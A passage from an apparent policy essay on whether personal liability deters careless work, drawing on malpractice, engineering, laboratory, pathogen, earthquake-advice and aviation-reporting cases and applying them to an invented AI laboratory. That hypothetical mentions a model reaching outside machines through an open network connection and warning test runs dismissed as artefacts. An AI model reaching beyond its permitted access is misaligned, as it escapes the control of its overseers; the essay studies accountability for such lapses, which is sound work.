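The doctor's motive is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a precaution is worthwhile. That depends on how often the test finds something, what happens when it does, the price of the test, and any harm from the scan or from false alarms. Studies of the military health system or of damage caps can rarely measure all of this. Courtemanche and Garuccio infer waste because treatment fell with no detectable change in outcomes. They may be right about most of that treatment and still miss a few patients who needed it.

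Researchers also differ over which losses to count. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that abolishing malpractice liability would look like a success by most of the measures in their review, since doctors would stop practising defensively and more people would probably become doctors. Injured patients would get no compensation, but their losses do not appear in figures for spending or the supply of doctors.

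### How far a laboratory resembles a hospital

The researcher in the invented laboratory had to judge whether four strange test runs were a fault in the test or a warning about the model. A doctor faces a similar problem when a scan shows an ambiguous shadow. Both need expert knowledge that a jury lacks, and both work with standards that leave room for disagreement, though the laboratory's are much less settled. Frakes and Jena found that care improved when states raised the standard for the areas with the weakest care. Doctors there could copy methods that already worked elsewhere, but AI researchers don't have such methods to copy yet.

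A model's release, like a birth, involves several people. Currie and MacLeod's results support giving each of them a clear share of the blame, so that a team lead who plays down a warning can't rely on the company to bear the consequences. The Florida results are a reason to make sure accusations are accurate. If researchers react the same way to justified and unjustified claims, a large number of weak lawsuits could lead them to avoid risky safety experiments as well as careless ones.

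Patients usually know who treated them and when, but an AI system may injure strangers through a chain of customers and other software, and nobody may be able to trace the harm to one researcher's decision. Doctors also hear about lawsuits regularly because so many patients sue. In Fang and colleagues' study, doctors returned to normal in about eight weeks, so a laboratory that saw one major lawsuit every few years might be unusually careful for only a short time. Delay would also be a problem. When Currie and MacLeod wrote, the average claim in the National Practitioner Data Bank took six years from injury to settlement, and an AI laboratory would replace a model many times in six years.

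Caution may also cost doctors less money than it costs laboratories. Many doctors can charge for an extra scan, so defensive testing may increase their income, whereas a laboratory earns nothing from two more weeks of testing.

Caesarean sections are a closer comparison to high-risk research than scans are, because an unnecessary caesarean is quicker and better paid than a natural birth but also riskier. Currie and MacLeod found that obstetricians performed fewer caesareans when they were more accountable for their own mistakes, which supports the case for personal liability. But the same degree of liability would probably change a laboratory's decision less, because a laboratory that waits may lose its lead to a competitor, while an obstetrician who waits for a natural birth loses only some time and part of a fee.

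## What happened when engineers and scientists were prosecuted or lost their licences?

Regulators and prosecutors have punished so few engineers and scientists that hardly anyone has measured what their colleagues did afterwards. Two engineers in Missouri lost their licences after a single collapse, whereas most American doctors with five or more paid malpractice claims keep practising. A few other engineers and scientists have faced prison over a design, an experiment or a piece of advice. The jobs of these engineers and scientists were closer to the invented researcher's than a banker's or a doctor's is.

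### The engineer's seal

In the United States, engineers who design buildings for the public need a state licence. The engineer in charge stamps the drawings with a personal seal, which certifies that she prepared them or supervised the people who did. She answers to the licensing board for the whole design, including the parts a junior colleague drew. Ordinary managers have more protection from liability for what their subordinates do, under *Meyer v. Holley*.

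In 2003 Missouri's licensing board sought to discipline the engineer Bruce Bird for sealing plans that an architect had begun without his supervision, even though Bird had reviewed and modified them first and nobody claimed that the final plans were substandard, according to *Bruce F. Bird, P.E. v. Missouri Board of Architects*. The seal's meaning in a lawsuit is more contested. vLex's *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability* describes claimants who argued that the seal alone creates a duty to injured people, beyond the ordinary duty of professional care.

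Missouri's best-known case began on 17 July 1981, when two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200 (*Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*, Los Angeles Times).

In the original drawings, both walkways hung from the same long steel rods, one directly above the other. The steel fabricator preferred shorter rods, so it proposed hanging the upper walkway from the ceiling and the lower walkway from the upper one. The connections on the upper walkway then had to carry the weight of both, about twice the load in the drawings. The engineers' firm approved the change without calculating whether the connections would hold. Federal investigators later found that even the original design would have carried only about 60 per cent of the load required by the city's building code.

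The engineers also had a warning in 1979, when part of the lobby roof fell during construction. They promised to check the steelwork in the lobby but missed the fault in the walkways.

Daniel Duncan had run the Hyatt Regency project, and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had sealed the drawings. Missouri's licensing board began proceedings against both men and the firm in 1984. After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found all three grossly negligent, according to Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*. The board revoked their licences in January 1986, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Gillum also surrendered his Wisconsin registration, on terms that barred him from reapplying without the state board's permission (Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects,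 Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors, 1988).

Both men risked losing their licences throughout the project, but neither did the calculation. The engineers and the fabricator each seem to have assumed that the other would design the connection. The threat of a penalty may deter someone from knowingly skipping a test, but it does much less for someone who hasn't noticed that a test is missing. The case may have helped later engineers more, because it made clear that whoever seals the drawings is also responsible for the connections.

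That benefit is plausible, but no study seems to have compared structural failures before and after the case, or between states with strict and lenient boards. Walkway collapses were so rare before 1981 that even a long period without one would be weak evidence of a benefit.

### Volkswagen's diesel engineers

Duncan and Gillum's clients wanted safe walkways, whereas Volkswagen wanted its cars to pass an emissions test, and its engineers worked carefully towards that goal. They programmed the cars to recognise an official test and run the pollution controls fully only during it. This was a far more sophisticated version of what some New York mechanics did when they cleared a car's fault codes. The deception became public in September 2015, and the company pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States in 2017.

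In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in the diesel test scandal (Connor, 2025). Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months (Euronews, 2025). The fraud cost drivers €2.1 billion, according to Claims Journal (2025). In 2017, American courts had sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years.

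Unlike the firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model, Volkswagen did not want its engineers to behave properly, and an engineer who objected risked his career. German law already allowed up to ten years in prison for serious fraud, but the software was designed to hide the offence. If an engineer thought he had a 1 in 100 chance of going to prison for four and a half years, his expected sentence would be about 16 days, which is small compared with the benefit of a promotion.

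An engineer working on buildings can refuse to seal a drawing. Engineers who design products for a manufacturer usually need no licence, so one who objects has no formal veto and the company can give the work to someone else. The threat of prison might still strengthen her position, since she could tell her manager that neither of them should take the risk. But this would work only if they both thought someone might find out.

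American researchers helped to expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on real roads. From 2017 European regulators required road tests for new models. Where diesel cars have become cleaner since then, the cause may be better tests, fear of prison or both. There is no comparison group for separating the effect of the prosecutions from that of the tests.

### The death of Sheri Sangji

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to draw up a chemical that catches fire in air. The plunger came out and the chemical ignited. She was wearing a synthetic sweater and no laboratory coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

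State investigators found that Sangji had not been trained properly. They also found that UCLA's safety department knew that staff in almost all laboratories routinely worked without lab coats (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023, *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*). In December 2011 prosecutors charged the Regents (the university's governing board) and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory. Harran faced four felony counts of wilfully violating safety standards and up to four and a half years in prison. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described the case as probably the first American criminal prosecution over an accident in an academic laboratory.

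The Regents settled in July 2012, accepting responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory, promising new safety measures and endowing a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name (Los Angeles Times, *UC regents strike plea deal in UCLA chemistry lab death*, 2012). In June 2014 prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against Harran if he met certain conditions for five years. He had to do 800 hours of community service, teach chemistry to inner-city students in the summers and pay $10,000 to a burn centre (Daily Bruin, 2018). A judge dismissed the case in September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections (Chemistry World, *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*). Harran never went to prison and remained a professor at UCLA.

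Harran's final penalty was light, but other professors could not have known that in 2009. University safety officers told Galasso and colleagues that many laboratory heads were "terrified", and some said that the fire could have happened in their own laboratories. In December 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science also decided to withhold an honour from Harran, and a safety specialist remarked that an accident could now end a young chemist's hopes of a major prize.

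### Did the laboratories become safer?

UCLA expanded its safety training and inspections. About 3,300 people took its safety classes in 2007 and nearly 21,800 in 2012. Inspections rose from around 1,100 in 2008 to 4,500 in 2012, and from 2010 some of them were unannounced. But these figures don't show whether the classes and inspections prevented burns, and a university facing legal action would have increased both whether or not they did.

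Galasso and colleagues went further by studying what chemists published. They begin with a model in which a professor divides effort between research (*r*) and safety (*s*), and her payoff is

r − δ(1 − s) − (s²/2 + r²/2 + ρsr)

The term δ is how much she expects to suffer from an accident, through liability, damage to her reputation and concern for her staff. The term ρ is positive if safety work makes research harder and negative if it makes research easier. Her best choices are

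s = (δ − ρ)/(1 − ρ²) and r = 1 − ρs

If ρ is 0.5, raising δ from 0.6 to 0.8 increases her safety effort from 0.13 to 0.40 and reduces her research effort from 0.93 to 0.80. If ρ is 0, her safety effort rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and her research effort doesn't fall. The model assumes that more liability produces more safety effort, so we can't use it to test that claim. The data can show only how much the change reduced research.

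Stricter safety rules seem to have reduced chemists' research output very little. Galasso and colleagues studied University of California chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017, excluding Harran's. They compared 512 "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals and biological materials, with 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computing. After 2008 the wet laboratories published about 3 per cent fewer papers than expected from the comparison, a difference that could be due to chance. They also published about as many highly cited papers as expected. This is encouraging for a competitive field, because these chemists were competing with others at different universities and apparently adopted much stricter rules without falling behind.

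The evidence on safety is weaker. The eight UCLA wet laboratories that had relied most heavily on dangerous chemicals published less work involving them, but the university's wet laboratories as a group did not. Compared with UCLA's other 34 established wet laboratories, each of the eight published 1.17 fewer papers a year that mentioned dangerous chemicals. Most of the fall was in papers mentioning flammable chemicals. The eight also became less likely to try dangerous compounds that no UCLA laboratory had used before, and their riskiest projects stayed closer to their earlier work.

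The chemists in these eight laboratories probably did become more cautious for several years. Galasso and colleagues chose this small group because its earlier chemical use was extreme, and use in such groups often moves back towards the average without any cause. But that would not explain why the fall was concentrated in flammable chemicals, the kind that killed Sangji, or why it faded after 2015. The study did not measure injuries, so we don't know whether fewer staff were hurt.

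It is also impossible to say how much of the caution came from Harran's prosecution, because fear of liability and the new rules arrived almost together, as Galasso and colleagues acknowledge. The timing is weak evidence that the rules mattered more, since the fall in flammable chemicals was largest in 2013 and 2014, after the Regents' settlement had imposed detailed procedures on every campus. At the university's Davis campus, training and inspections did not increase much until that settlement, although safety officers had talked to chemists about hazardous materials soon after the accident.

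A professor who fears being held liable may also struggle to make her laboratory safer if she doesn't know what her staff are doing. In a survey commissioned by UCLA's new Center for Laboratory Safety, about 40 per cent of postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26 per cent of professors and other senior scientists, according to The Scientist's *Lab Safety in the Spotlight*.

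### Prison terms for handling pathogens

Congress directly threatened another group of scientists, those who work with biological agents, with prison. In late 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, made it a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison to knowingly possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as genuine research. The act also barred certain people, including anyone under indictment for a serious crime, from possessing "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list.

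A second law, passed in 2002, required everyone who held select agents to register and provided for inspections and security standards. The government also began to vet each person with access. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had approval, according to Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security*. Some agencies added their own rules, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* cites a separate security directive for military laboratories.

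These crimes were aimed mainly at thieves and terrorists. The PATRIOT Act does not cover a scientist who works carelessly with a registered pathogen for a legitimate purpose, though she may break the later safety rules. In 2015, for example, the US Army discovered that one of its laboratories had for years been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. The threat of prison for knowing possession could hardly have deterred this mistake, because the staff did not know they were making it.

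### Thomas Butler's missing vials

The most famous defendant of the period was Thomas Butler, a plague expert at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he told his safety officer that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. About 60 investigators arrived. Butler then admitted he had destroyed the vials and said that not telling the officer the truth was a "misjudgment", according to CIDRAP's *Report of missing plague specimens in Texas was false alarm*.

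Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges against Butler, many of them about money. The jury acquitted him of the central charge of lying to investigators and of most of the charges about plague, according to a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists. It convicted him on 47 counts, three over a mislabelled package of bacteria he had sent to Tanzania and 44 over payments for research contracts. Butler told the US District Court that the bacteria belonged to the Tanzanian government and that the package had harmed nobody.

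The judge sentenced Butler to two years in prison and ordered him to pay a $15,000 fine and $38,675 in restitution (Tanne, 2004, *Infectious diseases expert sentenced to prison and fined*). He also retired from the university and gave up his medical licence (Los Angeles Times, *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare*). He served 19 months and was looking for a scientific job in May 2006, when the Supreme Court refused to hear his case (Miller, *Supreme Court won't hear Butler case*).

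Butler's case is a poor test of the new select-agent rules. They had taken effect only in February 2003, and the original indictment did not accuse him of breaking them, as noted in The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians*. But other scientists could still see that after Butler reported missing bacteria, falsely as it turned out, investigators went through his finances, taxes and post. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

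### What the pathogen laws cost

The best numbers come from Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted American research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and was not on the list of regulated pathogens.

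Dias and colleagues found that more researchers published more papers each year after 2002, although many scientists had expected the laws to drive people out of the field. New authors arrived, more organisations worked together, and research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Authors also entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

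The striking change was in cost. The last column is worked out from the paper counts that Morse reports.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Funding per anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. But funding per *Klebsiella* paper also rose, so the laws can't have caused the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, funding per paper rose by a factor of 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

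Even those figures probably overstate the burden of the rules. After the attacks, the government put far more money into biodefence, and funding can grow much faster than the number of good ideas. Morse notes that the study also did not account for the kind of research being done, or for the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. A new vaccine trial in monkeys may cost far more than a study of bacterial genes and still produce one paper. Morse helped to lead the committee behind the original 1996 framework, so he had some reason to defend the rules, but the objection is sound. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase in funding, so it can't show what such an increase would have done without the laws.

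Dias and colleagues measured papers per dollar, not safety. That figure could fall because scientists were checking their work more carefully or because they were filling in forms. They also could not isolate the effect of the threat of prison, because criminal penalties, registration, background checks and new locks all arrived within about two years and applied to the same pathogens. No laboratories faced prison terms without the paperwork, or the reverse, so there was no group to compare.

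Accident reports are more relevant evidence, but they don't show whether releases became rarer after the laws, because there is no comparable count from before. Between 2004 and 2010, facilities sent the government 727 reports of lost or released select agents, 639 of them about releases, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments. A rise in reports could mean more accidents or more honest reporting.

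### Earthquake advice in L'Aquila

The scientists convicted in Italy in 2012 had assessed the risk of an earthquake, not handled anything dangerous. On 31 March 2009, after months of small tremors in the city of L'Aquila, an official commission met there to assess the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, an official from the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they were releasing energy. On 6 April a major earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some victims said that the reassurance had persuaded their families to stay indoors.

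A judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than prosecutors had asked for. He blamed them for assessing the risk superficially, not for failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the other six and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed that outcome a year later.

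Experts responded to the verdict long before the acquittal. The physicist who then led the national risk commission and several colleagues resigned within a day or so. About three months later, in January 2013, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany passed on a warning of possible strong shocks, and thousands of people spent the night outside their homes, but no major earthquake followed.

That warning may have been defensive practice. An adviser who fears prison for false reassurance can protect himself by warning every time, even if people stop listening. But L'Aquila had also given officials a good reason to take tremors more seriously, and one warning isn't enough to establish which motive prevailed. Comparing the number of warnings in Italy before and after 2012 with the numbers in another earthquake-prone country would be much more informative.

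### Security officers at Uber and SolarWinds

In late 2016 hackers stole the records of 57 million Uber customers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach, and Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to it days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. New managers revealed the breach a year later and fired Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2025.

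Timothy Brown was in charge of security at SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers used to reach its customers in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Brown and the company, alleging that they had misled investors about how good its security was. A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025, so Brown was a defendant for two years but no court found against him.

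A jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach, and he could have avoided prosecution by telling the investigators about it. Brown had a less clear rule to follow, because companies describe their security in general terms and every large company has weaknesses. The commission also relied on presentations and messages in which SolarWinds staff had described those weaknesses frankly, which gives security officers who are worried about liability a reason to keep such remarks out of writing.

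The difference matters in the invented laboratory, where the team lead called four strange test runs "probably an artefact". If he believed it, he made a judgement, like the experts in L'Aquila, that a court could later call careless. Deleting the runs from the summary would have been closer to what Sullivan did. He would know exactly how to comply with a rule against hiding known results, but a rule against misjudging them may only lead him to call every result alarming, as an adviser in Tuscany might, or to find a job where he doesn't have to make such judgements.

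Since Sullivan's conviction, many security officers have said they worry about personal liability and want insurance before accepting a job. It is hard to tell whether the conviction has also made them disclose breaches sooner, because American rules have required listed companies to report serious breaches promptly since late 2023.

### How far each case can be trusted

The table ranks the cases by how well they can show an effect of punishing individuals.

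| Case | Comparison | Outcome measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Wet and dry laboratories; eight high-hazard laboratories and 34 others | Papers and the chemicals in them | New rules arrived with the fear of liability |
| Pathogen laws | Listed pathogens and *Klebsiella* | Papers, authors and funding | No measure of safety |
| L'Aquila | None | None systematically | A few reactions soon after the verdict |
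| Hyatt Regency | None | None | Disasters of this kind are very rare |
| Volkswagen | None | None | Emissions tests changed as well |
| Uber and SolarWinds | None | None | Disclosure rules changed as well |
| Butler | None | None | Mostly convicted over money |

Only the UCLA case and the pathogen laws have evidence beyond anecdote. UCLA ranks first because its evidence concerns the chemicals a laboratory uses, which have some bearing on whether staff get burned, while the evidence on the pathogen laws concerns papers per million dollars, which has no bearing on injuries. L'Aquila ranks third only because experts visibly acted after the verdict. The order of the remaining cases matters little, since none of them could show that punishment made anyone's work safer.

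These cases are also a biased sample, because prosecutions usually follow a disaster or scandal that the threat of liability failed to prevent. When the threat works, an engineer corrects a calculation and there is no disaster to report. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a storm could bring down the Citicorp tower in New York, which he had helped to design. He expected lawsuits and perhaps the end of his career, but he told the owners, and welders strengthened the joints at night. The public did not learn of it until 1995. His decision can't be credited to liability, since he had more to lose by speaking than by staying silent, but it shows how long a successful correction can stay out of the records that researchers use.

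## Does fear of punishment stop people reporting problems?

LeMessurier reported a fault in his own design when silence would have been safer for his career. People in dangerous jobs often face the same choice over smaller mistakes, such as when a nurse notices a wrong drug just before giving it. These near misses reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. But the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who made the mistake, so punishing carelessness can also punish people for reporting it.

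Suppose the researcher in the invented laboratory discovers that the model reached outside machines because she had left a network connection open. Nobody else knows yet. Leaving her conscience aside, she would compare two costs:

cost of reporting = r × S

cost of silence = d × (S + C)

Here S is the penalty for the careless mistake and C is any extra penalty for hiding it. The chance that she is punished if she reports the mistake is r, and the chance that somebody finds out if she doesn't is d.

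If S is $200,000, r is 50 per cent, d is 5 per cent and there is no extra penalty for hiding the mistake, reporting it costs her $100,000 and keeping quiet costs her $10,000. Raising S to $2 million might make her check the connection more carefully beforehand. But if she still makes the mistake, reporting it costs $1 million and keeping quiet costs $100,000, so keeping quiet saves her $900,000 instead of $90,000.

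A penalty for concealment can make reporting the cheaper choice, but at the original figures it would have to exceed $1.8 million. If better records raised the chance of discovery to 40 per cent, a penalty above $50,000 would be enough. If immunity instead cut her chance of punishment after reporting to 5 per cent, even a small penalty for concealment would be enough.

### Better hospital units recorded more errors

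Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Her 1996 study found that they had more recorded errors, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her paper.

Medical investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports from staff. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their managers and colleagues, and 159 of 289 replied. Recorded errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Units had higher recorded error rates where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74) and their unit's performance (0.76) more highly. Adjusting for how ill the patients were did not weaken the pattern.

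Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse who had made a mistake in a punitive unit: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

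The most persuasive evidence comes from separating the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with good coaching. For errors that the chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance. A chart review depends much less on staff being willing to report errors, so the good managers had probably increased the reporting of errors more than the number of errors.

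Still, the sample was only eight units. The survey question closest to fear of punishment was whether a mistake is "held against you", and its correlation with error rates was 0.44, which isn't statistically significant in a sample that small. The nurses were also reacting to their managers, and the threat of court action might affect them differently.

Feeling safe may not be enough to make people report problems. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of radiotherapy staff in which physicians felt safer speaking up than staff in some other professions did, but used the incident-reporting system less. Perhaps they preferred to sort problems out in person, or thought reporting was somebody else's job.

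### Limited immunity for American pilots

In January 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, stopped punishing pilots who reported near collisions in the air. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) confirmed that this immunity also covered controllers and anyone else involved. The FAA ended the policy on 31 December 1971, according to the official chronology quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

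Three years later, a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, credits the crash with prompting the first American reporting system.

The FAA started the system in 1975 and soon asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports, so that pilots would not have to confess to the body that could punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. NASA sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, and keeps no copy unless the report describes a crime or an accident. The FAA promises not to use other reports against anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or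 suspension if the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident
- reported it to NASA within 10 days
- has not had a violation found against her in the previous five years

The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

Reports eventually rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The immunity probably helped, but air traffic also grew and pilots had time to get used to the system. The waiver also gives a pilot a reason to file whenever she thinks somebody may have noticed her mistake, so some of the 32,000 reports may concern events the FAA would have heard about anyway.

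### Denmark's reform of 2001

In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to release the contents of pilots' and airlines' reports. Christensen, a director at the regulator, told a conference that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Fear of publicity is the obvious explanation, but the airlines had complained about the release and some may have withheld reports in protest.

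Danish air traffic controllers also kept quiet about losses of separation, where two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared punishment, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The chairman of their association described the problem on national television in 2000, and parliament unanimously changed the law the following year.

The new law required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report a long list of safety events, and made it an offence not to. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing who made a report is also an offence. An employer may retrain controllers or take them off duty for safety, but not as punishment.

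These rules reinforce each other. When two aircraft come too close, the pilot and the controller will often both notice. If only the pilot reports it, the controller can be punished, but if both report it, neither can. The law therefore makes incidents more likely to be discovered and reduces the risk of being punished for reporting them.

| | Year before | First year after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 | 980 |
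| Losses of separation they reported | 15 | 40–50 |

These figures come from the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The total rose 65-fold, but this overstates the effect of immunity because the new list included faults in radar and communications equipment, for which nobody would have blamed a controller. Losses of separation are a better test because they can be the controller's fault, and reports of them only about tripled. The earlier figure is 15 in both rows, so either controllers had reported nothing except losses of separation or one of the numbers is a mistake.

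Pilots had an older reporting system, so the change in their reports is easier to interpret. Their reports rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003). But the duty to report, confidentiality and immunity from punishment were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The fall in reports after 1997 suggests that confidentiality mattered a lot. The controllers' employer also set up a department to investigate reports and tell the people who filed them what it had found, which may have convinced people that reporting was worthwhile.

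Danish aviation staff kept reporting, whereas the Chinese doctors returned to their old habits within eight weeks of a lawsuit. The Danish regulator received an average of 3,700 reports a year until early 2007. Dekker and Laursen note in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* that other organisations also received many more reports after making reporting confidential. However, fear may persist in some places. FlightGlobal reports that when Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, set up a voluntary reporting system, most reports came from pilots. Eurocontrol's experts worried that controllers in some countries still feared their employers or the courts.

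### Do more reports lead to fewer accidents?

Reports make flying safer only if somebody acts on them. Danish regulators noticed from the reports that aircraft were often entering runways without permission, and began a campaign about it in autumn 2002. Such incidents in private flying rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

Reports may have risen in 2003 simply because the campaign taught pilots to report these incidents. The later fall is more encouraging, because the reporting system as a whole still received many reports. But most of the incidents happened at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so a change in traffic there could explain much of the fall. The incidents were also hazards rather than accidents. Serious accidents are so rare in a country with about 1,700 aircraft that detecting a change in their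 number would take many years.

Vogus and Sutcliffe found in *The Safety Organizing Scale* that hospital nursing units with stronger safety practices had fewer reported medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. Four of six studies reviewed in *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* linked positive safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. One of the four found that nurses who said they reported every event also said errors happened less often.

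This looks like the opposite of Edmondson's result. A unit may record few errors because it is safe or because its staff don't report them, and most of these studies can't fully distinguish the two. But if a good safety culture makes people more candid, recorded errors should rise. When they fall anyway, the real improvement may be larger than the recorded drop. The evidence is weaker where the same nurses rated both their unit's attitudes and its errors, since a nurse who likes her unit may rate it well on both.

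None of these studies shows that granting legal immunity reduced injuries. There is fairly good evidence that fear suppresses reports, and it is easy to see how a reported hazard could be fixed, but the benefit to passengers and patients is still largely inferred.

### Making silence the riskier choice

Governments can require people to report problems as well as offer them immunity. The aviation reporting systems that people admire for their forgiveness are often compulsory. Denmark fines people who fail to report, and Britain and New Zealand also require aviation reports. Britain's regulator has promised not to prosecute an accidental breach that it learns about only from a report, unless there was gross negligence.

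A personal penalty for concealment has a big advantage over one for harm, because people can always avoid it by being honest, as Joseph Sullivan could have done at Uber. But it does little if discovery is unlikely, which is why the threat had to be so large for the researcher with a 5 per cent chance of being discovered.

Misconduct is more likely to be discovered when colleagues speak up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17 per cent of them. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care fraud may be easier for employees to spot, but the size of the gap suggests that rewards help. Without a reward, employees had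 reason to stay silent, since 82 per cent of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had been fired, pushed out or given different duties.

Whistleblowers are most useful when several people know about deliberate wrongdoing. They help less with an honest mistake known only to the person who made it, such as the open connection. An organisation still depends on that person to report it.

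### Excusing error and punishing recklessness

Many aviation organisations now try to combine forgiveness and punishment in a "just culture". The psychologist James Reason, who popularised the idea, described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people can report safety problems but know which behaviour is unacceptable. He thinks a policy of never blaming anyone fails because it ignores people who knowingly and repeatedly take dangerous risks. He estimates in the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide that only about 10 per cent of the actions that contribute to bad events deserve blame.

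The guide defines negligence as failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, and recklessness as knowingly taking a risk without good reason. The guide's just culture punishes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, so it is more lenient than tort law.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether punishing negligence deters it. The American Law Institute, quoted in the guide, holds that the threat of punishment gives people a further reason to think before they act. Robinson and Grall, also quoted there, reply that someone unaware of a risk is arguably impossible to deter. The Hyatt Regency engineers' missed calculation supports Robinson and Grall, but an engineer more afraid of punishment might have checked.

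Under Reason's method for deciding whether to blame someone, investigators first ask whether she meant to cause harm, had taken drugs or knowingly broke workable rules. If not, they ask whether an equally qualified colleague could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, she is probably blameless. This "substitution test" protects people whose mistakes resulted from bad equipment or training. When laboratories are racing each other, however, it could also excuse researchers for cutting tests short, because those at every rival laboratory might have done the same.

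Investigators also apply the test when they already know the outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged the risk in advance, 24 per cent thought it should, while 57 per cent of those who learned that a flood had then happened thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Someone who takes a reasonable risk and is unlucky may therefore look reckless in hindsight.

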